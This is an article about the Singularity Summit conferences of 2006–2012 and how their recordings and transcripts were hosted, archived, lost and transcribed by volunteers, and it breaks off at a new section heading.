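# Recordings and transcripts of the Singularity Summit, 2006–2012

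## What the Summit was and what survives of it

The Singularity Summit was a yearly conference on advanced artificial intelligence and other fast-moving technologies, held in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York from 2006 to 2012. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, organised it. The Institute worked on how to make smarter-than-human machines safe, and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A page on its website lists 148 Summit talks, panels and introductions, nearly all with an audio file and about a third with a transcript.

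The "Singularity" of the title had two meanings from the start. Both appear in the press release for the first Summit, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The organisers used the word for the hypothetical creation of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who gave the keynote, used it for a coming period of technological change so fast that human life would never be the same. His looser sense could also cover talks on longevity, energy and the economy, and later programmes included many of these.

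Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. MIRI credits itself, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Tyler Emerson, then the Institute's executive director, wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) that he had created it himself. All of them were involved in the first Summit, as was Stanford University, whose Symbolic Systems Program was the official host. The Institute was only one of six co-sponsors, which included Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website. Thiel and Emerson moderated.

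The first Summit was a free, one-day event on Saturday, 13 May 2006, in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. In 2007 the Institute ran the event itself, over two days (8–9 September) at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Emerson kept the ticket at $50 to attract a large crowd, and about 600 people came, according to the journalist Ronald Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007). The 2008 Summit went back to one day, 25 October, at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. Bruce Klein's registration notice, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008), set a limit of 500 places. The Institute now needed the event to earn money. According to the announcement *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), earlier Summits had done well in the media but not as fundraisers.

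The Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit* (2009) announced that the next Summit would be held at the 92nd Street Y in New York on 3–4 October 2009. The event was much bigger by then. Forbes, in *The Transhumanists* (2009), reported more than 800 people in the hall and a price of $498 for the weekend. The 2010 Summit was at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco on 14–15 August, according to *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010). The Summit returned to the 92nd Street Y on 15–16 October 2011, as The Kurzweil Library announced in *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011). The last one was held on 13–14 October 2012 at the Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco, a booking listed in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

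Kurzweil and Thiel came back year after year, and Yudkowsky spoke at every Summit from 2006 to 2011 except in 2008. Other speakers included academic AI researchers and roboticists (Rodney Brooks of MIT, Marcus Hutter, Melanie Mitchell), people from large technology companies (Peter Norvig of Google, Justin Rattner of Intel), philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, economists, neuroscientists, and novelists including Vernor Vinge and Cory Doctorow. Some guests had little to do with AI. James Randi, a stage magician and professional sceptic, spoke in 2010 on scientific consensus, and Steven Pinker spoke in 2012 on the history of violence. Not every speaker believed in the Singularity. The 2006 organisers invited the environmental writer Bill McKibben to give a talk titled "Being good enough", and planned to show him on stage as a life-size 3D image sent from Maine.

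### The sale and the new name

Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, was separate from the Institute despite the similar name. It taught business leaders and students about new technologies on a campus at a NASA research park. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Singularity University approached the Institute in late 2011 about buying the Summit, and the deal closed in December 2012. The newsletter called the sale the non-profit version of a start-up's "successful exit" and credited Michael Vassar, the Institute's former president, and Amy Willey, who organised the last three Summits, with building something worth buying.

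Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it was acquiring the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web domain singularity.org along with the Summit. The Institute would continue under another name and help produce the Summit "in some succeeding years". Singularity University planned a larger Summit based on its own courses, with AI and robotics as one of several tracks alongside energy, medicine and entrepreneurship.

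Neither side gave a price when announcing the deal, but the Institute did explain why it was willing to sell. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run it since 2011 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit and through Less Wrong, a discussion site closely tied to the Institute. The movement was now big enough to supply researchers, if the Institute could afford to hire them. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", the Institute's term for advanced AI whose goals are safe for people. By 2012 the name "Singularity" probably suited the buyer better than the Institute, because the word's meaning had broadened since 2000, as Muehlhauser observed in the buyer's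 press release.

On 30 January 2013, MIRI (2013) announced its new name, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The stated reason for the change was to avoid confusion with Singularity University. The Institute deliberately chose a bland name because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding one. The old domain was part of the sale, so MIRI promised a new website at intelligence.org before 5 March.

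MIRI's new website, intelligence.org, opened on 28 February. *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), the post that introduced it, pointed readers to an archive of "all Singularity Summit talk videos, audio, and transcripts" from the seven years. Singularity University had listed the conference, the brand and the domain among its purchases, but had not mentioned past recordings. MIRI kept its archive page and moved it to the new site, which is why the recordings are there even though the conference belongs to Singularity University.

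The change of name also makes the old material harder to search. On MIRI's site, the September 2012 newsletter uses the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", four months before the Institute announced that name, while the December 2012 newsletter still uses "Singularity Institute". Somebody evidently replaced the old name in some documents and not in others, so a search for either name alone will miss things, and the appearance of "MIRI" in a text doesn't show when it was written.

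### The archive page

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page opens with a short description of the conference, then lists the seven Summits, newest first. Each entry gives a speaker and a title, followed where available by links marked "mp3" for the audio and "transcript" for the text. Video has no separate label, so a count can include only audio and transcripts.

| Summit | Entries | Audio files | Transcripts |
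|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 2007 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| 2008 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2009 | 31 | 31 | 5 |
| 2010 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| 2011 | 24 | 21 | 6 |
| 2012 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| **Total** | **148** | **140** | **51** |

These are counts of listings, and the listed files may not all still open. Some entries are not talks; the fifteen for 2006 include an introduction, two question-and-answer panels and a "follow up" by Kurzweil.

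Audio of the Summit is nearly complete, but the transcripts are unevenly spread. Of the 51 transcripts, 36 are from 2007 and 2012. The other five Summits have 15 transcripts among 106 entries, and 2008 has none. Anyone who wants to search or quote the talks is therefore working mainly with two of the seven years. Volunteers made the transcripts, and some of their work never reached the page, so a missing transcript doesn't mean that a talk was judged unimportant. The page has no transcript of Chalmers's 2009 lecture on simulation and the singularity or of Bostrom's 2006 talk on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

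Forty-six entries have both audio and a transcript, and 94 have audio but no transcript. Five have a transcript but no audio. Three of these are from 2007, including Stephen Omohundro's talk on self-improving AI; the others are Yudkowsky's 2010 talk and a 2011 session on the business side of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. The remaining three entries have neither audio nor a transcript, so the archive has no substitute if their videos are lost. They are José Cordeiro's 2010 talk on the future of energy, the 2011 debate between the economist Tyler Cowen and Michael Vassar on economic stagnation, and the 2011 talk by Ken Jennings, the *Jeopardy!* champion, on computers that "think".

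The description at the top of the page is out of date. Its first sentence still says that the Summit "is an annual conference" and that MIRI and Singularity University produce it jointly. That wording must date from after the sale, when the two still expected to share the work. All seven Summits on the page took place before the sale. The "Update!" heading near the top has no update under it.

Parts of MIRI's description do not fit every Summit. It says that about 25 speakers appear each year "over the course of two days", but the Summits of 2006 and 2008 lasted one day each. It also says that the event "regularly attracts over 800" people, which fits the Forbes figure for 2009 but not 2007, when Bailey put the crowd at about 600, or 2008, when Klein's notice allowed for 500. The sentence seems to have been written about the later, larger Summits and then applied to the earlier ones.

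The entries also contain errors. Two panels from 2007 are both titled "Third panel discussion", one with Neil Jacobstein, Ben Goertzel and Paul Saffo and the other with J. Storrs Hall, Thiel and Charles Harper. The panel with Hall was presumably the fourth. The page doesn't name the speakers on the 2006 panels. For most years it lists talks roughly alphabetically by title, which makes a known talk easy to find but doesn't show the order in which people spoke.

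The archive's omissions are more serious, because MIRI announced it as holding "all" the talks. The clearest case is from 2010, when Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, and Dennis Bray, a biologist, each gave a talk and then debated whether science would soon be able to emulate living systems realistically. The archive page has both talks but not the debate. A video of the debate was online, and *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index on Less Wrong that covers the Summits up to 2011, lists it separately. MIRI's page is later than the index, so either the debate was dropped between the two or whoever built the page worked from another list.

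The index is also incomplete. It omits the 2010 talks by Cordeiro and Yudkowsky, although *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), an earlier Less Wrong post, had included Yudkowsky's among the first videos from that year. Each list has something from 2010 that the other lacks, so compiling a full programme for that year requires both.

Even together, the two lists omit at least one talk, Ned Seeman's on DNA at the 2009 Summit in New York. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported it while blogging live from the hall. It is unclear whether anyone filmed the talk.

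Four other announced speakers have no entry for the year in question. The Institute announced the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for 2008 and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock for 2009, and The Kurzweil Library's notice for 2011 listed the roboticist Robin Murphy and the television personality Casey Pieretti. They may have cancelled, or they may have spoken and left no recording. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom the organisers announced for 2006, could be one of the voices in the unnamed panels. The announced speakers best match the page for 2007, when it includes all seventeen from Emerson's press release.

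## How the talks were filmed and posted

Video from all seven Summits went online. For the six that can be dated, the wait ranged from about two weeks to almost a year. Nobody seems to have kept a list of posting dates, so the evidence comes from speakers, bloggers and journalists who mentioned that videos were up. The table gives the earliest dated report for each year except 2007, for which there seems to be no report from the time. Videos may have been online for a while before anyone mentioned them, so each date is the latest on which the first ones can have appeared, and the posting lag, the time from the last day of a Summit to that first report, is a maximum.

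| Summit | Event | First dated report of video | Where the videos were | Posting lag (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May 2006 | 10 May 2007 | Posted by the Institute, host unnamed | 362 days |
| 2007 | 8–9 September 2007 | None from the time | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2008 | 25 October 2008 | 13 February 2009 | Viddler, for at least one talk | 111 days |
| 2009 | 3–4 October 2009 | 4 November 2009 | Vimeo | 31 days |
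| 2010 | 14–15 August 2010 | December 2010 | Vimeo | about 4 months |
| 2011 | 15–16 October 2011 | 1 December 2011 | Vimeo and YouTube | 46 days |
| 2012 | 13–14 October 2012 | 27 October 2012 | FORA.tv | 13 days |

The lag in posting videos shrank over the years, except in 2010, when it grew. The real decrease may be smaller than it appears, because more people were blogging about the later Summits and would have noticed new videos sooner. The dates also mark only the first videos posted from each year's Summit. In at least 2009 and 2010, some talks went up later.

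### The early years: audio first

In the first two years, the Institute published audio before video. About two months after the 2006 Summit, an audience member described it in *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post that linked to audio of every presentation and slides for most of them. The videos took until the following spring. On 10 May 2007, 362 days after the Summit, Cory Doctorow, who had spoken there, wrote on the group blog Boing Boing that the Institute had posted full videos. He thanked a "Tyler", presumably Tyler Emerson. If Emerson had just sent him the news, the wait for the videos was close to 362 days.

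The audio came faster in 2007. By 25 September, sixteen days after the Summit ended, IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) had a link to an MP3 of the futurist Jamais Cascio's talk. (IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank.) According to the same notice, a team had interviewed Cascio the night before the Summit, and the Singularity Institute's website offered the interview as a QuickTime download of about 65 megabytes and in a Flash player on the web page. So the Institute could put a short film online in under three weeks. The talks took longer, probably because there were many more of them to edit. On 1 October, Omohundro (2007) wrote on his website, in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, that edited video would be available "soon".

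It is unclear how soon the videos of the 2007 talks were posted. The Institute's website had a page for the talks by the end of September 2007, but it probably held only the audio, since a visitor described it as a place to download and hear them. The videos were presumably online by late 2011, when *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* included the 2007 talks, and they may have been up for years by then.

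These early notices also help explain gaps in MIRI's archive page, such as the missing audio of Omohundro's talk. Omohundro linked to the audio in October 2007, along with a recording of the panel discussion that followed, so the file was lost or left out later. The 2007 list also had a fifth panel, with Christine Peterson, James Hughes and Yudkowsky, and a separate dialogue with Kurzweil. The MIRI page combines the two into a single entry, a "dialogue with Ray Kurzweil" credited to the three panellists.

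*Singularity Summit 2008*, a write-up on the website The Daily Grail, reported the organisers' promise to release audio and video of that year's talks in December. The first dated sign of the videos is from 13 February 2009, when the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, announced that they were "now online" and linked to his own talk. This suggests that the organisers missed their deadline by some weeks, although Modha may have been slow to notice the videos. At least one of the 2008 talks was hosted on Viddler, a commercial video site.

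### Vimeo and YouTube

By 2009 the organisers were treating online video as part of the event. At the opening in New York they asked the audience to turn off their phones and not use flash, and told them to expect videos on the web, according to an attendee's notes, typed in the hall and shared in the mailing-list thread *Singularity Summit: Exchange Notes?* (2009). Vassar had also invited David Orban to film conversations with the speakers, and Orban's website introduced the first before the Summit, in *Singularity Summit 09 coming up in New York* (2009).

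The 2009 talks were on Vimeo within a month, on the channel of Michael Anissimov, who was the Institute's media director by 2012. On 10 November The New Atlantis (2009) reported that all but a few of the videos were up. Its blogger picked out the best talks, listing Chalmers's lecture first, and linked to the video and the blog's own report for each. MIRI's archive page has no transcript of Chalmers's lecture, so the blog's report is useful to anyone who wants a written account.

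The 2010 videos took about four months to appear and came out in batches. The Less Wrong post *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* initially listed eight videos, later corrected to twelve, just over half of the 21 entries on MIRI's archive page. One of the twelve was Cordeiro's talk, which may survive only on video.

In 2011 an audience member seems to have posted videos of the talks before the Institute did. The Less Wrong thread *Singularity Summit—some videos* opens with a link to unofficial recordings on YouTube, which one reader thought looked as if they had been filmed on a mobile phone. Another reader then found the Institute's official channel, where the picture was much better, through Marginal Revolution, an economics blog co-written by Tyler Cowen, one of the 2011 speakers. That reader did not remember seeing the official videos mentioned on Less Wrong, so the Institute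 had apparently not made sure that people there knew about them.

The first dated report of the official videos is *The Complete 2011 Singularity Summit Video Collection*, which the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2011) posted on 1 December. It embeds 22 videos but lacks the debate between Cowen and Vassar. Danaylov had attended the summit that year. In earlier years he had stayed at home and watched all the videos, which he called the "second best" option.

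Eleven days later another blogger posted three of the talks in *Jason Silva, Christof Koch, Jaan Tallinn* (2011) and told readers that the Summit's YouTube page had all of that year's videos "as well as all past years". If that is right, by December 2011 YouTube held talks that had first appeared on at least two other hosts. In January 2013 IEET republished a 2011 talk by the novelist David Brin in *So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?* (2013) and credited it to the "SingularitySummits" channel. The accompanying text still listed the October 2012 Summit as the next event.

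### What the camera missed

The comments under the Less Wrong post on the 2010 talks give the fullest account of what the videos were like to watch. The most detailed complaint was about the video of a talk by Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. He relied heavily on slides to discuss how brain research and machine learning might together lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. The video mostly showed Hassabis and only occasionally cut to the slides.

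At 13 minutes and 52 seconds into one talk, the camera stayed on the speaker while he explained a graph. People in the hall could look at the graph as he spoke, but viewers at home had to memorise the explanation, skip back to a point where the slide was visible, and fit the two together. Pausing did not help, because the graph was not on screen during the explanation. The viewer who described this problem felt "like a jerk" for complaining about something free. Another replied that it had probably bothered everyone who watched the talk.

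MIRI's archive page has audio and a transcript of Hassabis's talk, but neither contains the graph. One reader of *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* considered the talk the best of the Summit but searched for its slides online and couldn't find them. The 2006 Summit served its remote audience better in this respect, even though it had no video, because anyone could view the slides for most talks while listening to the audio.

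Readers wanted the slides at full size instead, with the speaker in a corner of the picture. One remembered that a service called Omnisio had matched slides to video for an earlier series of talks, until YouTube bought the company and closed it. Eventually a volunteer added the slides to one talk, by Hassabis, and posted that version on a personal website, where it would stay available only as long as someone kept the page running.

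Other faults mattered less. One viewer found that the picture shook during Yudkowsky's talk and stopped looking at it, but the talk made sense by ear. Vimeo was a bigger obstacle for some people, who got only a still image of the speaker. At least two of them were using Firefox; one reported that some videos played and others never started. Fellow readers suggested refreshing the page several times or opening a new tab, and someone had success with Safari. One person asked whether the Institute could put the videos on YouTube. A year later they were there, according to a blogger who described the channel in December 2011.

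### FORA.tv and the 2012 talks

In 2012 the Institute used FORA.tv, a San Francisco company founded in 2005 that filmed conferences and lectures and showed them on its website. Andy Plesser (2011) reported that the site began as a free portal and later started charging for some events. According to Beet.TV (2011), advertising still paid for most of the site in January 2011, and FORA.tv's videos got nearly four million views a month, mostly on other websites. A subscription of $5 a month removed the advertisements.

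Some of the events behind the paywall were expensive. *Now Online* (2011), a notice for a finance conference, listed access to the recordings at $39.95 and in-person attendance at $895. Digital Trends reported that the 2012 New Yorker Festival was sold for $9.95 a session or $99.95 for everything, though other events on FORA.tv were free.

The Summit talks were evidently free to watch in a web browser on FORA.tv. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), sent on 7 November, announced that the full programme was online there and mentioned no charge for watching. For people who liked to speed talks up, it suggested signing up for a free trial, downloading the high-definition file, and playing it in a program such as VLC that can change the playback speed. Keeping a high-quality copy required an account that was free only for a trial period. Few casual viewers would have bothered, which mattered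 when the website later closed.

The videos were up well before that newsletter. The science writer Carl Zimmer embedded the FORA.tv video of his own talk in *Our Viral Future* (2012), on the National Geographic website, on 27 October, and a blogger linked to the full set the next day in *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012). The talks probably came online in the last week of October, since Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the 2012 Singularity Summit* (2012) described the videos as yet to appear, and the first reader's comment under that post is from 26 October. They could have come online earlier if the post went days without a comment.

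It is less clear when the videos reached YouTube. On 10 December the same blogger published a second post, *Singularity Summit 2012*, with videos of all seventeen programme items, each under its own heading. These could have come from FORA.tv's player or the Summit's YouTube channel, and no dated report settles the matter.

The FORA.tv copies are gone. The company's chief executive told Beet.TV (2013) that by September 2013 it had given up on subscriptions and advertising and was instead selling filming and webcasting services to conference organisers. The change left little commercial reason to keep a large public library. FORA.tv took down its collection of more than 25,000 videos on 31 August 2018 and dissolved the same year, and by July 2019 its website had disappeared. Players embedded elsewhere, such as the one on Zimmer's page, stopped working because they depended on the site.

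Yidio's *FORA.tv Technology Season 2 Episode 15*, a page in a guide to streaming services, still lists Luke Muehlhauser's talk as an episode of a television series, with a note that no service seems to offer it. The page gives 13 October 2012 as the date the episode "first aired". This is almost certainly the date of the event, because it was the opening day of the Summit, about two weeks before anyone reported seeing the videos. Dates in such listings therefore don't show when a talk went online.

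MIRI's own files matter more for 2012 than for any other year. The archive page has audio for all seventeen entries, but the audio is a better substitute for video in some talks than in others. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2012), in *Q&A*, answered questions from New York over Skype, and a listener misses almost nothing by not seeing him. He appeared on a big screen, and the organisers had turned off the building's wireless network to support the live call. Peter Norvig demonstrated a computer system that sorted images from YouTube videos into groups of objects, and the audience needed to see the images.

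## How volunteers indexed and transcribed the talks

By late 2011, six years of Summit videos were scattered across several websites, and the best guide to them was a Less Wrong post titled *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. It has 127 entries, from the introduction to the 2006 Summit to Ken Jennings's talk in 2011.

Michael Anissimov almost certainly wrote the post. In the comments, the poster offered to upload interviews and gave a staff email address under the name "Michael". MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) names Anissimov as media director and lists "uploading old videos to Vimeo and YouTube" among the month's smaller jobs. The email address is at intelligence.org, a domain the Institute adopted only in 2013, so someone must have changed the comment later.

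The post dates from the autumn of 2011, since it covers the Summit of 15–16 October and one commenter promised to finish some transcripts by 1 December. In another comment, apparently from the same weeks, someone complained that the Institute's page for volunteers didn't yet have the 2011 videos. Some official 2011 videos were therefore probably online in November, before Danaylov's collection of 1 December.

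Readers corrected the list as they used it. One found that a stray line-break code in the addresses had broken three of the 2011 links, those for Alexander Wissner-Gross's talk, the debate between Cowen and Vassar, and the talk by Dileep George and Scott Brown. Another asked what had happened to David Brin's talk and to Sharon Bertsch McGrayne's on the history of Bayes' theorem. The replies were "Fixed" and "Added". When a reader asked about future updates, the answer was a joke that there would never be any, followed by a promise that there would, but the list still stops at 2011.

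The index's 2007 entries contain a mistake that nobody caught in the comments. The index credits "Superstition and Forgetfulness", a talk on two supposed essentials for artificial general intelligence, to Wendell Wallach. MIRI's archive page credits it to Sam Adams and lists another talk by Wallach, "The Road to Singularity", which the index omits.

The archive page is almost certainly right. In September 2007 the Institute's website listed the two talks on consecutive lines, so whoever compiled the index probably took Wallach's name from one line and Adams's title from the next. The sociologist James Hughes, who spoke later at the same Summit, recalled in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007) that Wallach had talked about how to code ethical theories into computers. That fits "The Road to Singularity", whose subtitle includes the phrase "bioethical broad jumps".

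### How a talk became a transcript

The comments under the index are also the fullest account of how volunteers transcribed the talks. One of the jobs on the Institute's volunteer website was to transcribe Summit videos from a numbered list. A volunteer chose a talk, typed it out and emailed the text to Ken Myers, who collected the transcripts for the Institute. Volunteers couldn't reserve a talk on the website, so two of them could easily transcribe the same one.

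Volunteers began announcing their plans under the Less Wrong post instead. One was working through the 2009 talks in order. This volunteer thought it might make more sense to start with the most popular talks, but that people were less likely to transcribe the same talk if they followed the order of the list. Another claimed four talks from 2008 and said that if they weren't done by 1 December 2011, everyone should assume they never would be. This volunteer had skipped Eric Baum's talk and told the others so that they would notice the gap.

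Another volunteer preferred to choose talks by interest and promised four from three different Summits. The volunteer had already reworded Nick Bostrom's talk to almost a third of its length, because people take longer to say things than to write them. The work had been tedious, and the volunteer wanted to know whether anybody would like more such summaries before committing to them.

Submitting finished transcripts was harder than it should have been. The volunteer on the 2009 list had sent Myers two. Myers acknowledged them, but they hadn't appeared on the website, and the volunteer didn't know what had happened to them. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director that November, replied that Myers had been busy and asked for the texts himself. Anissimov then offered to take transcripts too and "post them somewhere". One person tried to send a transcript through Less Wrong, but it lost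 its italics and line breaks, so they had to ask for an email address. Another emailed Anissimov, copying Muehlhauser, to ask which of them wanted what.

### The missing transcripts

Volunteers reported in these comments that they had finished eleven transcripts. The archive page has none of them.

| Summit | Talk | Reported finished | On the archive page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Vernor Vinge and Bob Pisani, conversation on the Singularity | By 1 December 2011 | Audio only |
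| 2008 | Esther Dyson, personal genomics | By 1 December 2011 | Audio only |
| 2008 | James Miller, how society might react to the Singularity | By 1 December 2011 | Audio only |
| 2008 | Dharmendra Modha, IBM's research into emulating brains | By 1 December 2011 | Audio only |
| 2009 | Anders Sandberg, a technical roadmap for emulating brains | By 30 January 2012 | Audio only |
| 2009 | Randal Koene, why humanity needs brain emulation | By 30 January 2012 | Audio only |
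| 2009 | Itamar Arel, routes to artificial general intelligence | By 30 January 2012 | Audio only |
| 2009 | Ben Goertzel, beneficial artificial general intelligence | By 30 January 2012 | Audio only |
| 2009 | Stuart Hameroff, the neural basis of consciousness | By 30 January 2012 | Audio only |
| 2009 | David Chalmers, simulation and the singularity | By 30 January 2012 | Audio only |
| 2011 | Ray Kurzweil, from Eliza to Watson | No date given | Audio only |

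No source gives the reason. Myers acknowledged two of the texts, Sandberg's and Koene's, so at least those reached the Institute. Whatever went wrong with those two happened after the volunteer delivered them. Nothing shows whether the other nine arrived.

The gap in the 2009 transcripts looks more like a failed handover than a judgement about which talks deserved a transcript. The volunteer started with the third talk on the list, presumably because somebody had already done the first two, Vassar's introduction and a talk by Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute. The archive page has transcripts of both, but none of the next six talks, all this volunteer's. The Institute may also have put its own people first, since all five 2009 transcripts on the page feature Vassar, Salamon or Yudkowsky. It didn't do so consistently, because the 2011 transcripts include outsiders such as McGrayne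 and Sonia Arrison, who spoke on longevity.

The Institute was also reorganising when most of these texts were due. According to MIRI's progress report, in December 2011 it was having a new website built and developing a database of volunteers. Emailed files could easily have been lost then, though nobody at the time said that any were.

The eleven missing transcripts don't seem to be on another page. In 2013 MIRI started an index of transcripts, credited the volunteers, and sent readers to the archive page for "all transcripts of Singularity Summit talks". The index covers six other recordings, none from the Summit, including two online conversations between Yudkowsky and other scholars. The eleven transcripts may still exist if the volunteers kept their own copies. Adding them would raise the archive's total from 51 to 62, including the first four from 2008.

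Other promised work is harder to trace. Of the four talks that one volunteer chose by interest, only Arrison's has a transcript on the page, and someone else may have written it. The shortened version of Bostrom's talk isn't there, perhaps because it was a summary. Whoever finished Kurzweil's 2011 talk was also working on Stephen Wolfram's from the same year, which has no transcript either.

### Why 2007 did better

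Four years earlier, many transcripts of the Summit had come out quickly. The most likely explanation is the People Database Project, a blog that collected videos and transcripts of talks by people interested in life extension, AI and other new technologies. Fight Aging!'s *Pointing Out the People Database Project Blog* described it as an initiative of the website Accelerating Future and named Jeriaska as the blog's author.

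The project was already transcribing for this audience when the 2007 Summit opened on 8 September. That day, IEET republished one of the project's transcripts, of the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007). IEET said the recording came from the 2006 Summit, but neither the Less Wrong index nor the archive page lists de Grey for that year. He spends much of it explaining why he advises the Institute and why people should support its work, so it may have been a separate interview.

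Transcripts of the 2007 talks followed within eight weeks. On 29 October, Omohundro thanked Drew Reynolds for producing one and linked to it on Accelerating Future (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). Hughes's talk appeared on IEET's website on 2 November with a credit to the project. It is unclear whether Reynolds and Jeriaska were colleagues or the same person. Omohundro also thanked Reynolds for filming, editing and transcribing another talk that November (*Foresight Vision Talk*, 2007).

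Omohundro's Summit transcript included photographs and the original slides at the points in the text where he used them. Readers could study a slide next to the words that explained it, which viewers of Hassabis's 2010 video could not do. The same post linked to a video of the talk on the Institute's website. This link is the earliest dated evidence of video from the 2007 Summit, and it shows that at least one video was posted within 50 days of the talk.

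Only two Summit transcripts, Omohundro's and Hughes's, have a documented link to the project or its website. The evidence that the project transcribed most of the others is how even the coverage is. On MIRI's archive page, every individual talk from 2007 and the closing dialogue with Kurzweil have transcripts, and only the welcome and the four panels lack them. That pattern is more likely to have come from a project working through the whole programme than from volunteers choosing talks by interest. The project also had its own blog, so it could publish transcripts without waiting for the Institute.

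### Shared documents in 2012

In late 2012 the Institute moved its volunteer programme to Youtopia, a platform that divided work into "challenges" and gave volunteers points and awards for completing them. MIRI explained in its November newsletter that the old system had left most volunteers working alone, each with a different member of staff, and had made it hard to tell how much anybody had contributed. The Less Wrong comments of the previous winter support this account.

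Alongside Youtopia, the Institute relied heavily on Google Docs, which lets several people edit one document, together or at different times. For transcripts, Google Docs was probably a more important change than Youtopia. Volunteers no longer had to email a finished file and hope someone would post it, because the text was already online and the archive page needed only a link. Later corrections would also appear in the published version, which updates automatically every five minutes.

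The Singularity Institute made Ethan Dickinson its featured volunteer in December for transcribing the 2012 talks. Dickinson had discovered the Institute's ideas through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel, and said that Julia Galef's talk on rationality had brought on tears. Dickinson and Jeremy Miller transcribed Vernor Vinge's *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012). María Teresa Chávez joined them for *Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows* (2012), short talks by young people whom Thiel's fellowship paid to work on projects outside college.

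Sixteen of the seventeen entries from 2012 ended up with a transcript, all but Nathan Labenz's opening remarks. Youtopia was only part of the reason. The programme was short that year, the videos came online quickly, and Dickinson's persistence must have helped a good deal. Transcription of the 2007 talks had been nearly as complete without Youtopia.

### One session from call to text

The FORA.tv video of Kahneman's question-and-answer session, the Skype call that opened the second day of the 2012 Summit, is gone, but the archive page still has the audio and a link to the transcript. The transcript is a published Google document. Its heading names Dickinson and Miller and includes a link marked "Video" and directions to the archive page at its intelligence.org address, so somebody must have written or revised the heading in 2013 or later.

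When the moderator welcomed Kahneman "live via Skype, from Princeton, New Jersey", Kahneman corrected the location. The transcribers couldn't make out his first few words, so they typed "[xx 1:17] in New York actually". The "xx" stands for the missing words and 1:17 is evidently the time in the recording, so a reader can go to that point in the audio and try again. The location is clear without the missing words, because the moderator repeats "New York" in the next line.

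The session's title is also misleading because it describes Kahneman as an economist. As the moderator says when introducing him, Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in economics without ever taking a course in the subject.

The Thiel Fellows' transcript has worse gaps. Jimmy Koppel, a programmer, said that computers can now write faster code than people can, and gave the example of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of processing signals. In the transcript, the hand-written versions "are all beaten by [xx]", with no name for what beat them and no timestamp to help a reader find it in the audio.

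Mistakes the transcribers didn't notice are harder to deal with because nothing marks them. Vinge's transcript twice cites a "David Grinn" on how computers could extend the human brain. He almost certainly meant the novelist David Brin, but a search of the text for "Brin" will find nothing. "Carl Schrader", described in the transcript as a science fiction writer, is presumably Karl Schroeder.

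## Which talks reached the most people

The Summit talks can't be ranked by audience because nobody seems to have published viewing figures for them, and MIRI's archive page has no download counts for the audio. The reported audience sizes are for the hall. For example, MIRI reported in its November 2012 newsletter that over 600 people attended that year. FORA.tv's monthly viewing figure covered its whole library and dates from January 2011, well before the 2012 talks were added.

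View counts on YouTube and Vimeo wouldn't be enough to determine which talks reached the most people, because each count covers one upload and a talk can have several. In April 2010 one blogger embedded Chalmers's 2009 lecture from a Vimeo account in Anissimov's name, and in May another embedded it from an account called "Singularity Institute". These may have been two uploads, or the account may have been renamed. If the Summit's YouTube channel did hold the recordings from every past year by December 2011, it had another copy.

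Clips also make it harder to count a talk's audience. An attendee's post on We Blog the World included a short video excerpt of Steven Pinker's 2012 talk, while the full version was on FORA.tv. The total could reasonably include or exclude people who watched only the excerpt.

Lost copies are a bigger problem, especially for 2012. The Institute sent people to FORA.tv in the first weeks after that Summit, when interest was probably highest, and the view counts there disappeared along with the videos. Any comparison with earlier years would therefore understate the 2012 talks. Earlier uploads also had more time to gather views. A video posted on Vimeo in November 2009 had three years to do so before the 2012 talks existed. Counts for old talks that were copied to YouTube later are biased the other way, because they started at zero after many of the keenest viewers had already watched elsewhere.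 No public counter includes people who downloaded an MP3 or read a transcript.

The fairest comparison would be between view counts for talks from the same Summit, uploaded to the same channel at about the same time, with the date the counts were recorded. It would still rank only the copies that survive.

### What editors picked out

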